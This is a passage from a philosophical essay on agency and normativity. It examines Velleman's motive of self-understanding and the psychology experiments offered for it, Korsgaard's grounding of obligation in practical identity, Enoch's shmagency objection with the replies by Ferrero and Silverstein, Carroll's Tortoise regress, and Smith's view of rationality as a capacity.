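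In 1980, Grusec and Redler tested whether children just respond better to compliments than to instructions. They got children to give some marbles they had won to poor children, then praised some of the givers for sharing and told others that it showed they liked to help people. Among eight-year-olds, both remarks increased later gifts of marbles, but only the children told that they liked to help also gave away more of their coloured pencils. Neither remark affected five- and six-year-olds, and both worked equally well on ten-year-olds. Grusec and Redler suggested that the youngest children didn't understand what a character trait is, while the oldest could work out for themselves that they were helpful. That would explain the pattern, though it would be more convincing if they had predicted it.

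The children were alone when they gave away the later marbles, which an experimenter counted through a one-way mirror, so it is less likely that they only wanted to look consistent to other people. But "helpful" is a flattering description, and they may have enjoyed deserving it, so Velleman looked for people who live up to unflattering ones. In 1962 Aronson and Carlsmith asked people to pick out schizophrenics from photographs that really came from a Harvard yearbook, and gave them made-up scores. Some people's scores were low for a long time and then suddenly high. Given a chance to redo the last set, these people changed more of their answers than those whose scores had been low throughout, as if they would rather go on failing. Other researchers have only sometimes replicated this result, and Velleman didn't consider it clear evidence.

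William Swann found that people with a low opinion of themselves tend to choose partners who also think poorly of them. A desire for self-esteem doesn't explain this well. But Velleman admitted that these findings don't quite confirm Lecky's claim, because a poor speller who likes to be with people who know he can't spell isn't misspelling words to be true to himself.

In *The Self as Narrator*, another essay in the same collection, Velleman discussed a finding that Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987: asking people whether they expect to vote makes them more likely to do so. According to Velleman, far more people predict that they will vote than usually vote, yet turnout among those who predict it is above average. He concluded that many of them voted because they had predicted it. However, people who already mean to vote will also predict that they will, so this comparison doesn't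 show that the prediction had any effect. Showing that would require comparing people who were asked with similar people who weren't. Even if asking does raise turnout, it may do so by reminding people of the election or by making them reluctant to disappoint whoever asked. The voting result therefore adds little to the case for Velleman's motive.

### Mistaking exercise for anger

Velleman expected better evidence from emotions, because few people find it flattering to think of themselves as angry. In a 1962 experiment, Schachter and Singer gave people an injection they described as a vitamin. Two thirds of them actually received adrenaline, but only some of these people knew it would make their hearts race and their hands tremble. Each participant then joined an actor who gradually became either angry or giddy. Those who had received adrenaline without a warning were the most likely to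 behave as the actor did. Schachter and Singer thought these people had taken their unexplained arousal for anger or euphoria and acted accordingly.

Critics have repeatedly questioned the experiment's methods. Bem also noticed that the injection affected how people behaved more than what they said they felt. If their beliefs about their feelings caused their behaviour, the effect on what they said they felt should have been larger. Velleman suggested that the participants might have thought of themselves as angry without putting it into words.

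In 1974, Zillmann, Johnson and Day had someone provoke the participants, made the participants exercise hard, and then let them retaliate either soon afterwards or after a longer delay. Those who had to wait retaliated more. Physical arousal can't explain this by itself, because it fades with time. Zillmann proposed that people who have just exercised know why their hearts are pounding, but later mistake the remaining arousal for anger.

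A 1975 study by Cantor, Zillmann and Bryant supported this explanation. They found that, for a while after exercise, people remain physically excited but no longer feel that the exercise is affecting them. Participants who saw erotic material during that period reported more sexual arousal than those who saw it earlier or later.

In a 1981 study by Brodt and Zimbardo, shy people acted less shyly around strangers when they blamed their anxiety on something other than shyness. Berkowitz and Turner changed how angry participants thought they were with a particular person, which affected how severely the participants punished him but not how they treated someone else.

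These experiments are Velleman's best evidence, because self-esteem explains them poorly. But they can be explained without a desire to make sense of oneself. A man who thinks he is very angry may conclude that the other person treated him very badly, and punish that person more severely because the punishment seems deserved. A woman who decides that her nerves have nothing to do with the people she is with may stop expecting to embarrass herself, and so start talking. In both cases a belief about a feeling changes the person's view of the situation, and ordinary motives could then explain the behavior. To test Velleman's explanation, we would have to change what people think they feel without changing what they think of the situation.

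### Can reflection hold a motive back?

Mistakes about one's feelings also matter for theories that rely on reflection. A man who exercised a while ago could think carefully about how angry he is and still get it wrong, because arousal left over from the exercise influences his answer.

Katsafanas, in *Activity and Passivity in Reflective Agency*, distinguishes three claims that philosophers often conflate: that choices cause actions, that motives don't determine choices, and that reflecting on motives suspends their effects. He thinks that the first two are true on some readings, but that philosophical argument and empirical psychology show the third to be false. Yet philosophers need the third claim if they want to treat reflective action as the clearest case of a person being active.

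Suppose the woman outside the bar is considering whether to smoke. Her craving may make her think of how good a cigarette is with a drink, and it may make her doctor's advice seem less urgent. She has stepped back from the craving enough to think about it, but it still affects her thinking. If it sways her judgement of her reasons, it influences her choice both through its own strength and by turning her governing motive in favour of smoking, and she then smokes believing that she made up her own mind.

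Other theories of governance by reflection have the same problem. Frankfurt's addict may want to be moved by his craving only because the craving has shaped his view of it. Watson appealed to what a person would value in a calm moment, but people have to make many decisions when they are not calm. Bratman's theory may do somewhat better, since a policy the woman adopted at home could guide her at the bar without a fresh assessment, although her motives influenced her at home too. None of these philosophers can claim that reflection makes an action her own simply by freeing her from the influence of the motives she is reflecting on.

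Katsafanas concludes that we must reject the traditional accounts of what makes an agent active. This seems too strong as an objection to Velleman, who can allow a motive to influence someone's thoughts as long as it doesn't move her until she has settled on what to do. Such influence also isn't always a distortion. Hunger may make a man notice that he has worked through lunch, and that may be a good reason to stop. But Velleman would still have to explain which influences leave an assessment the person's own. Someone with a craving can't settle whether her assessment is her own just by reflecting again, because the craving may influence that reflection as well.

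### If people lack the motive

Velleman thought that his arguments might be of philosophical interest even if Lecky was wrong about people, because they would still show that there could be creatures that satisfy our concept of agency. Some philosophers think that no arrangement of ordinary mental states could amount to an agent who acts for reasons, and a single possible example would refute them. But Velleman had learned from experience that philosophers weren't interested in merely possible agents.

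If people act without wanting to understand themselves, this desire isn't an aim that behaviour must have to count as action, and Velleman has described at most one way of being an agent. His account also wouldn't stop the regress of endorsement for human beings. If the woman who wishes to stay off cigarettes has no motive to understand herself, that motive can't make the wish her own. She might still have the desire to act in accordance with reasons from Velleman's 1992 essay, which none of these experiments tested separately. Velleman could reply that people without the motive to understand themselves aren't agents in the full sense, but then nobody has ever fully acted, which is harder to believe than that he was wrong about agency.

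## Whether a commitment no agent can give up has authority

If the experiments had supported Velleman, and everyone who acts had a motive that nobody can disown, that might settle which motives are a person's own. It still wouldn't show that anyone ought to do what this motive favours. A man who can't climb a staircase without counting the steps may have the habit for life, but we wouldn't conclude that he has a reason to count accurately. He can at least wish to be rid of his habit, whereas Velleman's motive is supposed to lie behind every such wish. But this only means that nobody could reject the motive, and there might still be no reason for anyone to follow it.

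So the regress of justification continues, because we can still ask someone why they should follow any standard they offer. In *The Sources of Normativity* (lectures 1992, expanded version 1996), Christine Korsgaard tried to end the regress with a commitment that human beings have simply because they can reflect.

### Stepping back from an impulse

Korsgaard wanted to know what justifies the claims morality makes on us, rather than why people accept them. In one of her examples, a lawyer believes Hume's theory of morality. A rich client has died and left his money to medical research, but among his papers the lawyer finds a valid later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it. She would disapprove of herself for doing so, but according to Hume, people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts generally undermine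 the system of justice, and this one would do only good. So she decides that her disapproval gives her no reason to preserve the will, and that she should do whatever is most useful. But then she can ask why usefulness should move her, since she has found only that she is inclined to be moved by it too.

According to Korsgaard, any impulse can raise this question for human beings because we can turn our attention to our own desires, while other animals just act on theirs. When the woman outside the bar notices her craving, she can step back from it and ask whether it is really a reason to smoke. Katsafanas would point out that the craving may still influence her thinking, but Korsgaard mainly needs the claim that the woman can't go ahead without some answer while she is reflecting. If her desire survives the scrutiny, she has a reason. Korsgaard says the word "reason" refers to "a kind of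 reflective success".

The woman needs a principle to approve of a desire, and Korsgaard starts from Kant's account of where she gets it. If anything outside the woman's will imposed the principle on her, she wouldn't be free, and Kant counted her desires as outside her will. So she has to adopt the principle herself. But she has no reasons until she has a principle, so she has no reason to choose one principle over another. Kant concluded that the only requirement on a free will's principle is that the will can regard it as a law. He called this requirement the categorical imperative.

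Korsgaard accepts the argument but thinks it leaves open whose interests the law covers. Someone who acts on whatever he wants at the moment is following a law of a kind, and so is an egoist who looks after his own life as a whole. Only a law that all rational beings could agree to live by together is what she calls the moral law. (This also led her to deny that a person could be one of Frankfurt's wantons. Someone who always gives in to the desire of the moment must be treating it as a reason, and her commitment to that principle amounts to a second-order volition.)

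The person's practical identity decides between these laws. Korsgaard defines a practical identity as a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living. Most people have a jumble of them, such as parent, citizen, friend or member of a religion. Suppose the woman outside the bar has a young daughter. If she thinks of herself as a mother, the craving may fail the test, because she can't approve of risking her health for a cigarette while her daughter depends on her. Her reasons express her identity, and her obligations come from what that identity rules out. On this view, an obligation is unconditional when breaking it would mean losing an identity so basic that she would rather be dead.

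Korsgaard distinguishes authority from strength. People don't always do what they have decided on reflection to do, but she says they can't help thinking they ought to, and they punish themselves with guilt when they don't. She describes this as the acting self conceding to the thinking self its right to govern. But guilt by itself proves little. In her own example, the lawyer might hate herself for suppressing the will and still regard that feeling as groundless. Korsgaard would say that the lawyer's guilt goes against her reflection, whereas ordinary guilt follows from it. That difference is real, but it means the authority has to come from reflection, which has so far led only to an identity the lawyer happens to have.

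### From needing an identity to valuing humanity

People can give up particular identities. A citizen can emigrate, a believer can lose his faith, and even a mother can ask why it matters whether she lives up to being one. If she answers by citing another identity, such as being a member of her family, she can ask the same question about that. Korsgaard thought the questions end when the woman sees why she needs practical identities at all.

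1. A reflective being can't act unless she takes something to be a reason.
2. She can take something to be a reason only if she has some practical identity that she values.
3. She needs such an identity because she is human, which here means a reflective animal.
4. Her particular identities therefore have a claim on her only if it matters that animals of this kind live up to their identities.
5. So if she is to act at all, she must value her own humanity.

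Unlike being a mother or a citizen, being human is something an agent didn't choose and can't give up. Korsgaard concluded that human beings are valuable and that "Enlightenment morality is true."

Between the third and fourth steps, the argument moves from needing a practical identity to valuing it. A reflective creature plausibly needs some conception of herself to act, and this need explains why the woman has a practical identity. But she values being a mother because she loves her daughter, not because she needs an identity. If someone convinced her that mothers live up to their roles only because reflective animals need a role, she might find this interesting and go on caring for her daughter as before.

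Korsgaard defends the fourth step by arguing that a person who keeps reflecting will have to endorse whatever her commitments turn out to rest on. She applies this to communitarians, who argue that people are essentially members of particular communities and traditions. A communitarian who says that human life is meaningless without such ties is pleading on behalf of all human beings, no longer speaking as a member of his village, and he must think it matters that they get what they need.

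That seems right about the communitarian, since he chose to argue from human needs, but the mother hasn't argued that way. She might say that her daughter matters and that this needs no further reason. Korsgaard would object that this is realism, the view that some things give us reasons whatever we think of them, and she had argued that realists merely declare the questioning over. So the fourth step depends on her case against realism as well as on facts about reflection.

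She also relied on an argument she found in Kant, that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and so must take ourselves to be important. But something can give a status it doesn't have. A monarch can make people knights without being a knight. Even if the woman's interest in old maps makes them valuable, it doesn't follow that she is valuable, though she may be.

Even if we grant all five steps, they show only that nobody can act without valuing her own humanity, which is a claim about what people must think. Luca Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, discusses a similar limit that Barry Stroud found in 1968 in arguments against scepticism about the external world. Such an argument may establish that we can't consistently give up a belief, but this doesn't prove the belief true. Ferrero suspects that the limit may matter less for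 practical questions. Korsgaard has grounds to agree, because if "reason" just means what survives reflection, there is no further fact about reasons that we could miss when we reflect. Someone who thinks the word means more will object that we might have to value humanity even if it isn't valuable.

### The Mafioso's code

Commenting on Korsgaard's lectures, G. A. Cohen described an idealised member of the Mafia. This man sees no point in relieving suffering just because it is suffering, or in keeping a promise just because he made it. He lives by a code of strength and honour instead. When the code calls for something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, as a decent person might when her duty is hard.

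Cohen's Mafioso seems to have everything that Korsgaard's account requires for an obligation. He steps back from his impulse to run, asks whether it is a reason, and rejects it because of what he takes himself to be. If he gave in, he couldn't live with himself. Cohen argued that an account that applies equally well to this man and to a conscientious doctor describes what it is like to be under an obligation but doesn't show that either of them is right.

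In her reply, Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real. But she held that reflection has its own rule, which is to continue until no further question arises. If the Mafioso asked why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it depends on the value of his humanity. He would then have to value humanity in general, and so give up being a Mafioso.

Korsgaard's argument now depends on the rule that the Mafioso should go on reflecting. In the lectures, someone has finished reflecting when he is satisfied and ready to act, and the Mafioso is. He might have considered his code at length without arriving at Korsgaard's argument. If he ought to have gone further, his own endorsement can't be the reason, because he doesn't endorse going further. If the reason is a standard that holds whether or not he endorses it, Korsgaard has relied on a standard whose authority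 doesn't come from his endorsement, and we can ask where that authority does come from.

It is also unclear whether a Mafioso who accepted Korsgaard's argument would have to give up his code. She said in the lectures that discovering a more basic identity doesn't cancel the obligations that come with less basic ones, and that the more basic obligations don't always take priority. She left open how to settle such conflicts. So if the Mafioso had orders to kill a witness, he would have one obligation to spare the man and another to kill him.

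The Mafioso would also have to get from his own humanity to the witness's. Korsgaard agreed with critics of earlier arguments of this kind that consistency isn't enough. If the Mafioso's humanity gives him reasons, he must admit that the witness's humanity gives the witness reasons, but he can still deny that the witness's humanity gives him any. She tried to close this gap with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language only they could understand. She believed people think reasons are private because they think consciousness is. But the Mafioso may fully understand why the witness wants to live, and he doesn't seem to misunderstand anything when he treats this as the witness's problem.

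Cohen raised another difficulty by citing Hobbes, who said that a sovereign who can repeal the laws isn't really subject to them. If the woman outside the bar forbids herself to smoke, she can presumably lift the ban when she wants a cigarette. Korsgaard can say that lifting it takes a reason, and that the craving is a reason only if the woman can endorse it. But the ban would also end if she stopped thinking she owed it to her daughter to stay healthy. Only an identity she can't give up would bind her more firmly, and the Mafioso has that identity too.

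### The shmagent

Velleman, and Korsgaard in her later work, tried to derive authority from the nature of action. Velleman held that action aims at making sense of oneself, and Korsgaard that someone who acts is making herself into a unified person, which she called self-constitution. Philosophers call such theories constitutivist. If one of them is right, anyone who acts already has the aim it describes, so it seems that nobody who acts can ask why she should be subject to the standard that aim sets.

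David Enoch objected in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) that one can still ask whether one has a reason to be an agent. He granted, for the sake of argument, that action has whatever aim these philosophers say it has. But chess has an aim too. If a woman is playing chess and the building is about to collapse, advancing her rook may still be the correct move. The rules of chess bear on what she should do only if she has a reason to play, and she has no reason to go on playing.

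Enoch then imagined someone who takes the same attitude to agency. This person doesn't care whether the constitutivist classifies him as an agent. He may not count as one unless he aims at self-constitution, but he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that is supposed to turn behaviour into action. Enoch argued that to show that the standards of agency apply to this person, the constitutivist has to give him a reason to be an agent. That reason can't come from the standards of agency, because he is asking whether those standards have any authority over him.

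The shmagent may agree that there are things he ought to do, and even that he ought to be an agent. He denies only that the nature of agency explains why he ought to. This makes him harder to answer than the Mafioso, whom Korsgaard could at least accuse of not having thought enough.

Enoch's objection applies the regress of justification to one particular stopping place. The constitutivist offers a standard, and the shmagent asks why he should follow it. Moving the stopping place to a wider activity wouldn't help. Ferrero considers one such activity, "uberagency", which includes both agency and shmagency as optional parts. This would solve the problem if it were only that agency is too narrow, but Enoch could then imagine somebody who doesn't care about uberagency either, and so on without end.

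### Asking from the inside

Ferrero argued that agency differs from chess in two ways. The first is that people must be agents to do anything else intentionally, including playing chess and deciding to stop. The second is that a chess player can put the game aside while she considers whether to go on playing, but nobody can put agency aside while considering whether to go on being an agent, because weighing reasons is part of what agents do.

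So anyone who really asks why she should be an agent is one already. Even a woman considering suicide is looking for reasons, and if she decides on it she will rely on her agency until the end. Creatures with no interest in reasons exist, but they don't ask for any. If one happened to utter the shmagent's speech, Ferrero thinks it would challenge a philosopher no more than a parrot reciting it would.

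This reply shows that nobody can ask the shmagent's question from outside agency, but it doesn't show how an agent should answer the question when she asks it herself. Enoch made this point in a second paper. In his example, a philosopher writes a paper arguing that writing papers rather than books corrupts the mind. This puts her in an awkward position, but if her argument is good, other philosophers who write papers can't dismiss it by pointing that out. They have a problem whether or not anyone is in a good position to raise it.

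Ferrero agrees that an agent can ask whether she has reason to be an agent, and that his argument doesn't guarantee a favourable answer. But he denies that her reasoning would be circular. She relies on the standards of practical reasoning while asking whether to keep being guided by them, but she doesn't assume the answer. A committee that decides everything by majority vote might similarly vote on whether to keep doing so. The result counts because majority vote is the committee's current rule, and the members may vote to abolish that rule.

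The comparison also shows that a favourable result would prove little. Someone who doubted that majorities should decide things wouldn't be reassured to hear that a majority had voted for majority rule. The Mafioso's code could pass the same sort of test if it included a rule that an honourable man never abandons the code. Ferrero can reply that people can use outside standards to reject the code or majority rule, but not to reject agency. But if passing its own test is no evidence for a standard when we have other standards to check it against, it is hard to see why it would be good evidence when we have none.

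An unfavourable result would be stranger. Suppose a woman found that she had no reason to be an agent. It seems she should stop at once, but any step she took to stop would be a response to a reason, and responding to reasons is what she is supposed to give up. Ferrero thinks this paradox casts some doubt on whether it makes sense to ask agents to justify their agency. However, a conclusion may be true even if nobody can act on it. For example, it may be true that a man would enjoy a surprise party more if he didn't know about it, though he can't use this information to enjoy it more.

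### Unable to leave the game

In 2006, Enoch anticipated the claim that agency is inescapable. His shmagent admits that he can't leave the game of agency, but says he will play it half-heartedly and under protest, without making its aims his own.

Ferrero replied that nobody can merely pretend to be an agent. A man with a gun at his head may move chess pieces according to the rules without caring whether he wins, and we can say that he isn't really playing chess. But he is really acting, because he moves the pieces to stay alive. Likewise, anyone who went through the motions of agency for some purpose would be acting for that purpose. Someone with a strong craving, for instance, may also find it exhausting to live up to her own judgement, but she doesn't thereby reject it.

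That seems to dispose of the pretender, but not of the thought behind him, which is that someone who can't leave a game may still have no reason to play it well. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, gave the example of a reluctant patriot. The man thinks that patriotism is morally unjustified and would argue against it, yet the national anthem and the success of his country's tennis players move him. He has tried to stop caring about such things and failed. Someone who tells him that he does care is right, but hasn't answered his question, which is whether he should.

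The patriot rejects his feelings on the basis of his moral beliefs. Velleman would say that nobody has such a basis for rejecting the aim of action, and this is a good reply to the suggestion that we are all unwilling patriots about agency. But the patriot's alienation was useful mainly because it made the missing reason easy to notice. If he also lost the moral beliefs that led him to object, he would feel no conflict, but losing them wouldn't give him a reason to care about tennis.

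An agent can also have an aim without pursuing it well. In Velleman's own example, a chess player who hopes to lose to a child has to try for checkmate only enough to keep the game going. Reasons for playing well come from something else, such as a prize or the pleasure of a good game. If agency works the same way, its constitutive aim explains why every agent makes some effort toward it, but not why any agent should make more.

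### Whether the question makes sense

Matthew Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, defended constitutivism without claiming that agency is inescapable. He thinks that claim is obviously false, since anyone can escape agency by taking a pill. People can leave agency on purpose only by acting, but that doesn't make it inescapable. Similarly, Silverstein isn't trapped in his office even though he can leave it only by doing something there, such as standing up.

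Silverstein follows Velleman in separating two questions that "Why be an agent?" might express. One is whether to remain an agent. This question makes sense, and people ask versions of it when they consider taking a nap or having a general anaesthetic. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades has found a reason to end his agency permanently. Silverstein doesn't think such answers count against constitutivism. If action aimed at pleasure, the right action would always be the one that brought the agent the most pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately often miss it, so by this standard they might sometimes do better to stop deliberating, but the standard would still be what made it right to stop. Likewise, the soldier's reasons can count even if he doesn't find being an agent worthwhile, because he is an agent when he considers them.

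The question might instead be whether a creature that isn't an agent has reason to become one. Silverstein argues that this question makes no sense. A man who is fast asleep can't wake up for a reason, so it would be odd to insist that he has a reason to wake up. Similarly, if squirrels don't do things for reasons, we can't sensibly ask what reasons they have. Enoch can say that a shmagent, being so much like an agent, has reasons for "shmaction". But one could equally say that rocks have reasons for "raction", and making up the word wouldn't show that there are any. If the constitutive aim is what enables people to act for reasons, a creature without it would be more like a squirrel than an agent.

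But if the sleeping man's house is on fire, there seems to be a reason for him to wake up, even though he can't respond to it. Silverstein would probably say instead that there is a reason for his neighbours to wake him. Either way, the example shows that Silverstein is relying on the view that something can be a reason for a creature only if the creature can reason its way to acting on it.

The more important part of Silverstein's defence is his account of what gives a reason its authority. If constitutivists had to justify the aim of action by a further standard, the regress would continue. Silverstein says they should instead claim that being a reason simply *is* being related in the right way to the aim of action. Similarly, a chemist who says that water is H2O doesn't also have to explain why H2O should be water. On this view, the authority of reasons doesn't depend on whether agency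 itself is good. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* likewise argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents.

This reply to Enoch comes closest to stopping the regress of justification, because it neither adds a standard nor refuses a sensible question. But it succeeds only if reasons are considerations that make an action intelligible, and people can't check that by observing that they are agents. They have to ask whether the theory gives the right results about reasons. It implies that the irritable man's temper is some reason for him to shout at the waiter, and most of us think it isn't. A constitutivist may say that we are wrong about this, as people were once wrong about what whales are, but then he needs independent grounds for preferring his theory to our judgement.

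The defence is also available to nearly everyone. Silverstein used pleasure only as an illustration, but a philosopher who believed that reasons are facts about pleasure could say that this is just what reasons are, and dismiss the demand for further justification. So could a realist who thinks that suffering gives us reasons whether or not we care about it. The argument started from a commitment that nobody can give up, but it now rests on a claim about the nature of reasons, which the commitment does little to support.

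### Too thin to guide or too rich to be inescapable

Even if a commitment that nobody can give up had authority, we would need to know what it requires. This creates a dilemma for constitutivists. A commitment with so little content that everyone who acts has it may not rule anything out. But if it rules out some of the things people do, the people who do those things evidently act without it, or at least without living up to it.

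Korsgaard's lectures distinguish the categorical imperative from the moral law. The categorical imperative requires only that a person act on some law. Nobody can escape this requirement, but an egoist meets it, and so does someone who lives by the desire of the moment. Korsgaard admitted that her argument up to that point was "in one sense empty". The moral law does rule out killing witnesses, but a Mafioso can reject it and still act. Her argument about humanity was meant to show that he is nevertheless committed to it. If that argument fails at the fourth step, or at the step from his humanity to other people's, she is left with a law that anyone can satisfy.

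Velleman's theory has a similar difficulty, since a desire to act for some reason or other doesn't settle whether to smoke or go back inside. Kieran Setiya has argued more generally that the nature of agency is too slight a basis for principles about what to do. Silverstein thinks this objection can be answered, but treats it as entirely separate from Enoch's.

The objection that agency is escapable isn't separate from the objection that it yields no substantial principles, because a constitutivist's answer to one may weaken his answer to the other. Ferrero distinguishes the general concept of agency, which everyone shares, from particular conceptions of it, such as Velleman's and Korsgaard's. On the general concept, an agent is roughly someone who can respond to reasons and ask for and give them. Ferrero defends the inescapability of agency in this general sense, but he thinks any substantial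 principles would have to come from one of the richer conceptions.

Suppose a shmagent gives and asks for reasons like anyone else but has no interest in self-constitution. Ferrero says that such a person is rejecting only Korsgaard's conception of agency and proposing to replace it, not attacking constitutivism as such. That is correct, but it does little to defend Korsgaard. If the shmagent can reason without aiming at self-constitution, then self-constitution isn't the inescapable aim, and he can refuse the principles she derives from it. To answer him, she would have to show that his reasoning already involves self-constitution, and what Ferrero proves about the general concept of agency doesn't show this.

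The dilemma doesn't rule out a commitment that is both inescapable and useful. Someone who says he intends to get to London but does nothing about it arguably doesn't intend to get there. So perhaps anyone who has intentions must have some tendency to take the means to his ends. This requirement excludes a few ways of behaving but no ends, and the Mafioso, who plans his murders carefully, satisfies it better than most people.

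Bratman keeps the requirements on plans, such as consistency, without claiming that everyone who acts must be a planner and so is bound by them. He thinks their authority depends on a prior reason to govern oneself. Still, a person who rejected them couldn't train for a career or organise a holiday with friends, because both require planning. For most people that is reason enough to accept the requirements, but it depends on what they care about, and a determined sceptic could ask why they should care. The woman outside the bar can answer that she wants to be there when her daughter grows up.

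## Rationality as a capacity rather than a motive

The tendency to take the means to one's ends may be an ability rather than a motive. Someone who can add uses that ability on numbers, but the ability is not itself a number. Rationality may similarly work on a person's motives without being one of them. If so, he doesn't have to want to be rational before his reasons can move him, and the regress of endorsement would never begin, because there would be no extra desire for him to endorse.

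### The Tortoise and the missing step

The model for this view is a short comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the author of the Alice books, called *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a step from Euclid:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Z. Those two sides are equal to each other.

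The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not that the conclusion Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees as soon as he has written C in his notebook. But it hasn't yet granted that Z follows from A, B and C together, so Achilles needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he is still writing, with a thousand and one steps recorded and several million to come.

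The Tortoise grants every premise Achilles offers but never infers anything from them. Inferring is something we do with premises, so adding another premise is no substitute for it. Most people who accept A and B infer Z without ever having thought of C. They may also believe that the step is valid. In a note to *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Silverstein suggests that this belief needn't start the regress if it is a background condition for applying the rule rather than a premise.

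Carroll's regress has a practical parallel. The woman outside the bar wants to protect her health and believes that going back inside would help. Suppose this desire and belief can't move her unless she also has a desire to act on her reasons, and she acquires one. Now she wants to act on her reasons and believes that she has reason to go back inside. But that is just another desire with another belief about how to satisfy it. If the first pair couldn't move her without help, it is hard to see how the second could, and she seems to need a further desire to satisfy her desire to act on her reasons. James Dreier used Carroll's regress in a 1997 paper to argue that nobody could become ready to take the means to his ends by acquiring one more desire.

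The parallel with Carroll's regress doesn't defeat Velleman's governing motive. He allows that other desires can move someone without it, as when an addict's craving leads him to inject a drug. The governing motive adds its force to one of the competing motives, and it can do so without a further motive, just as most people infer Z without a further premise. The parallel refutes only the idea that every step from a motive to an action needs another motive behind it. At some point a disposition has to operate without the person representing it, either as a premise or as something she wants. But a desire may itself be such a disposition, so Carroll's regress doesn't settle whether rationality is a motive or something else.

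### Smith's third factor

Michael Smith, whose one-sentence version of the belief-desire account Hornsby attacked, came to think that rationality is a capacity rather than a motive. In *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) he revived Carl Hempel's view that we explain an action by citing the person's aims, their beliefs and the fact that they were rational. Davidson thought that rationality was a background assumption we make about anyone who acts, not a further part of the explanation.

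Smith's *Beyond Belief and Desire* (2011) illustrates the disagreement through the example of John, who wants to get muscly more than he wants anything else and is certain that he can do so by exercising. Davidson accepted a principle which implies that John will exercise if he does anything intentionally. Smith disagrees, because John may fail to put his desire and belief together and so never come to want to exercise. To act, John must have the capacity to be instrumentally rational, which is the capacity to want the means to what he wants, and he must use it on that occasion.

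Smith does more than redescribe the fact that John acted. Suppose John thinks he could also get muscly by exercising less and taking pills. He does this, and it is quicker, although he doesn't care how long it takes. He may be fully instrumentally rational and have simply picked one of two equally good means. If so, he also has a desire just to exercise, and would have acted on it if there had been no pills. Or he may tend not to form desires for means that take a long time to pay off, in which case we have no grounds for thinking he would have exercised without the pills. His ultimate aim, beliefs and behaviour are the same in both cases, so Smith concludes that the capacity makes a difference of its own. That meets Velleman's demand that whatever accounts for agency must have effects in the mind.

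Another of Smith's arguments against Davidson concerns desires and beliefs that cause a movement in the wrong way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to rid himself of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that he could do so by loosening his grip. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that they cause him to loosen his grip, but he doesn't do it intentionally. Philosophers commonly repair the account by requiring that the movement would have varied with his beliefs. If he had thought he needed to pull a pin instead, for example, he would have pulled it. Smith pointed out that meeting this requirement already takes a little instrumental rationality.

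The third factor might still be a desire under another name. Smith considers a shopper who faces three identical boxes of cereal and takes the middle one, as people tend to do. He says she exercises a capacity to pick when her desires don't favour any option. Someone could object that she must have wanted the middle box. Smith replies that if this desire appears only when there is a tie to break, and being rational includes having some such desire, then the two descriptions differ only in wording. A defender of Velleman might say the same about the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

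### Wanting the end and doing nothing

The difference between rationality as a capacity and rationality as a motive matters when someone fails to act rationally. Suppose John wants to get muscly, knows that he needs to exercise, and stays on the sofa.

If rationality is a motive, John's desire to do what he has reason to do is missing or too weak. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* describes a version of this idea on which people have a standing desire to take the means to their ends, whatever those are. Natural selection would favour creatures with such a desire, so it would not be surprising if most people had it. But then John merely lacks a common desire, as he might lack a desire for company, and it is unclear why we should call him irrational. Giving him the desire may not get him off the sofa either, because if he doesn't connect his ends with the means to them, he will only have a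 second end that he doesn't act on.

If rationality is a capacity, there may be nothing wrong with what John wants for its own sake. Smith says John either lacks the capacity to be instrumentally rational or has it and fails to exercise it. This distinction also matters for blame. People who do wrong because they lack a relevant rational capacity have an excuse, which is why we often excuse young children. A weak-willed person has no excuse, because he has the capacity to do better and doesn't use it.

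The motive model does better when John already wants to exercise but is tempted to stay on the comfortable sofa. Desires differ in strength and one can override another, as when the woman outside the bar judges that she should go inside but smokes anyway. Smith would say that she failed to control herself, which is true but leaves out the desire she failed to resist.

Finlay himself needs neither model, because he thinks that wanting an end already includes being motivated towards whatever one believes to be the means. On his view, if John has no motivation at all to exercise, he doesn't want to get muscly. That is probably true of many people who say they want to get fit. But Finlay requires only some degree of motivation, and John may be slightly tempted by the gym every day for a year without going.

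We can also ask why John didn't exercise his capacity. Exercising it can't be an action he performs for a reason, since acting for a reason would already require exercising it. So it must just happen when all goes well. Velleman could reasonably ask how it differs from the other things that happen in John's mind, and why we should credit John for it.

Smith's account is more useful for explaining the addict. Mele thought that the addict takes part in what he does, but defectively, which leaves open what the defect is. Besides instrumental rationality, Smith describes a capacity for self-control, by which people come to have desires and aversions that fit their beliefs about what would be wrong. An unwilling addict may be very good at getting heroin, so his defect isn't a lack of instrumental rationality, but he may be unable to bring his wants into line with his view of what he should do.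 If so, he doesn't lack an endorsement, because he has rejected his craving as firmly as anyone could.

The capacity view can also explain what is wrong in some cases of indoctrination, where endorsement seemed too easy to get. Smith discusses Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, a dictator's favourite son who grows up to torture people on a whim and, on reflection, wholeheartedly wants to be this sort of person. In one version of the story, JoJo's father has humiliated him until he believes that only his father's approval can give him any worth. He needs that approval so much that he would go on believing in his father's greatness whatever the evidence. In another version, he reads widely, writes a dissertation defending his unusual moral views, and becomes a celebrated professor before he takes over the country. Both JoJos approve of themselves equally, but only the first seems to lack the capacity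 to form his moral beliefs in the light of evidence, and Smith thinks this is why he seems not to be responsible.

### Deliberating without deliberating first

Smith's account makes no use of deliberation. Many philosophers have supposed that a person acts for a reason only if she has thought about it, or at least could have. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that this can't always be true, because deliberation is itself something people do for reasons.

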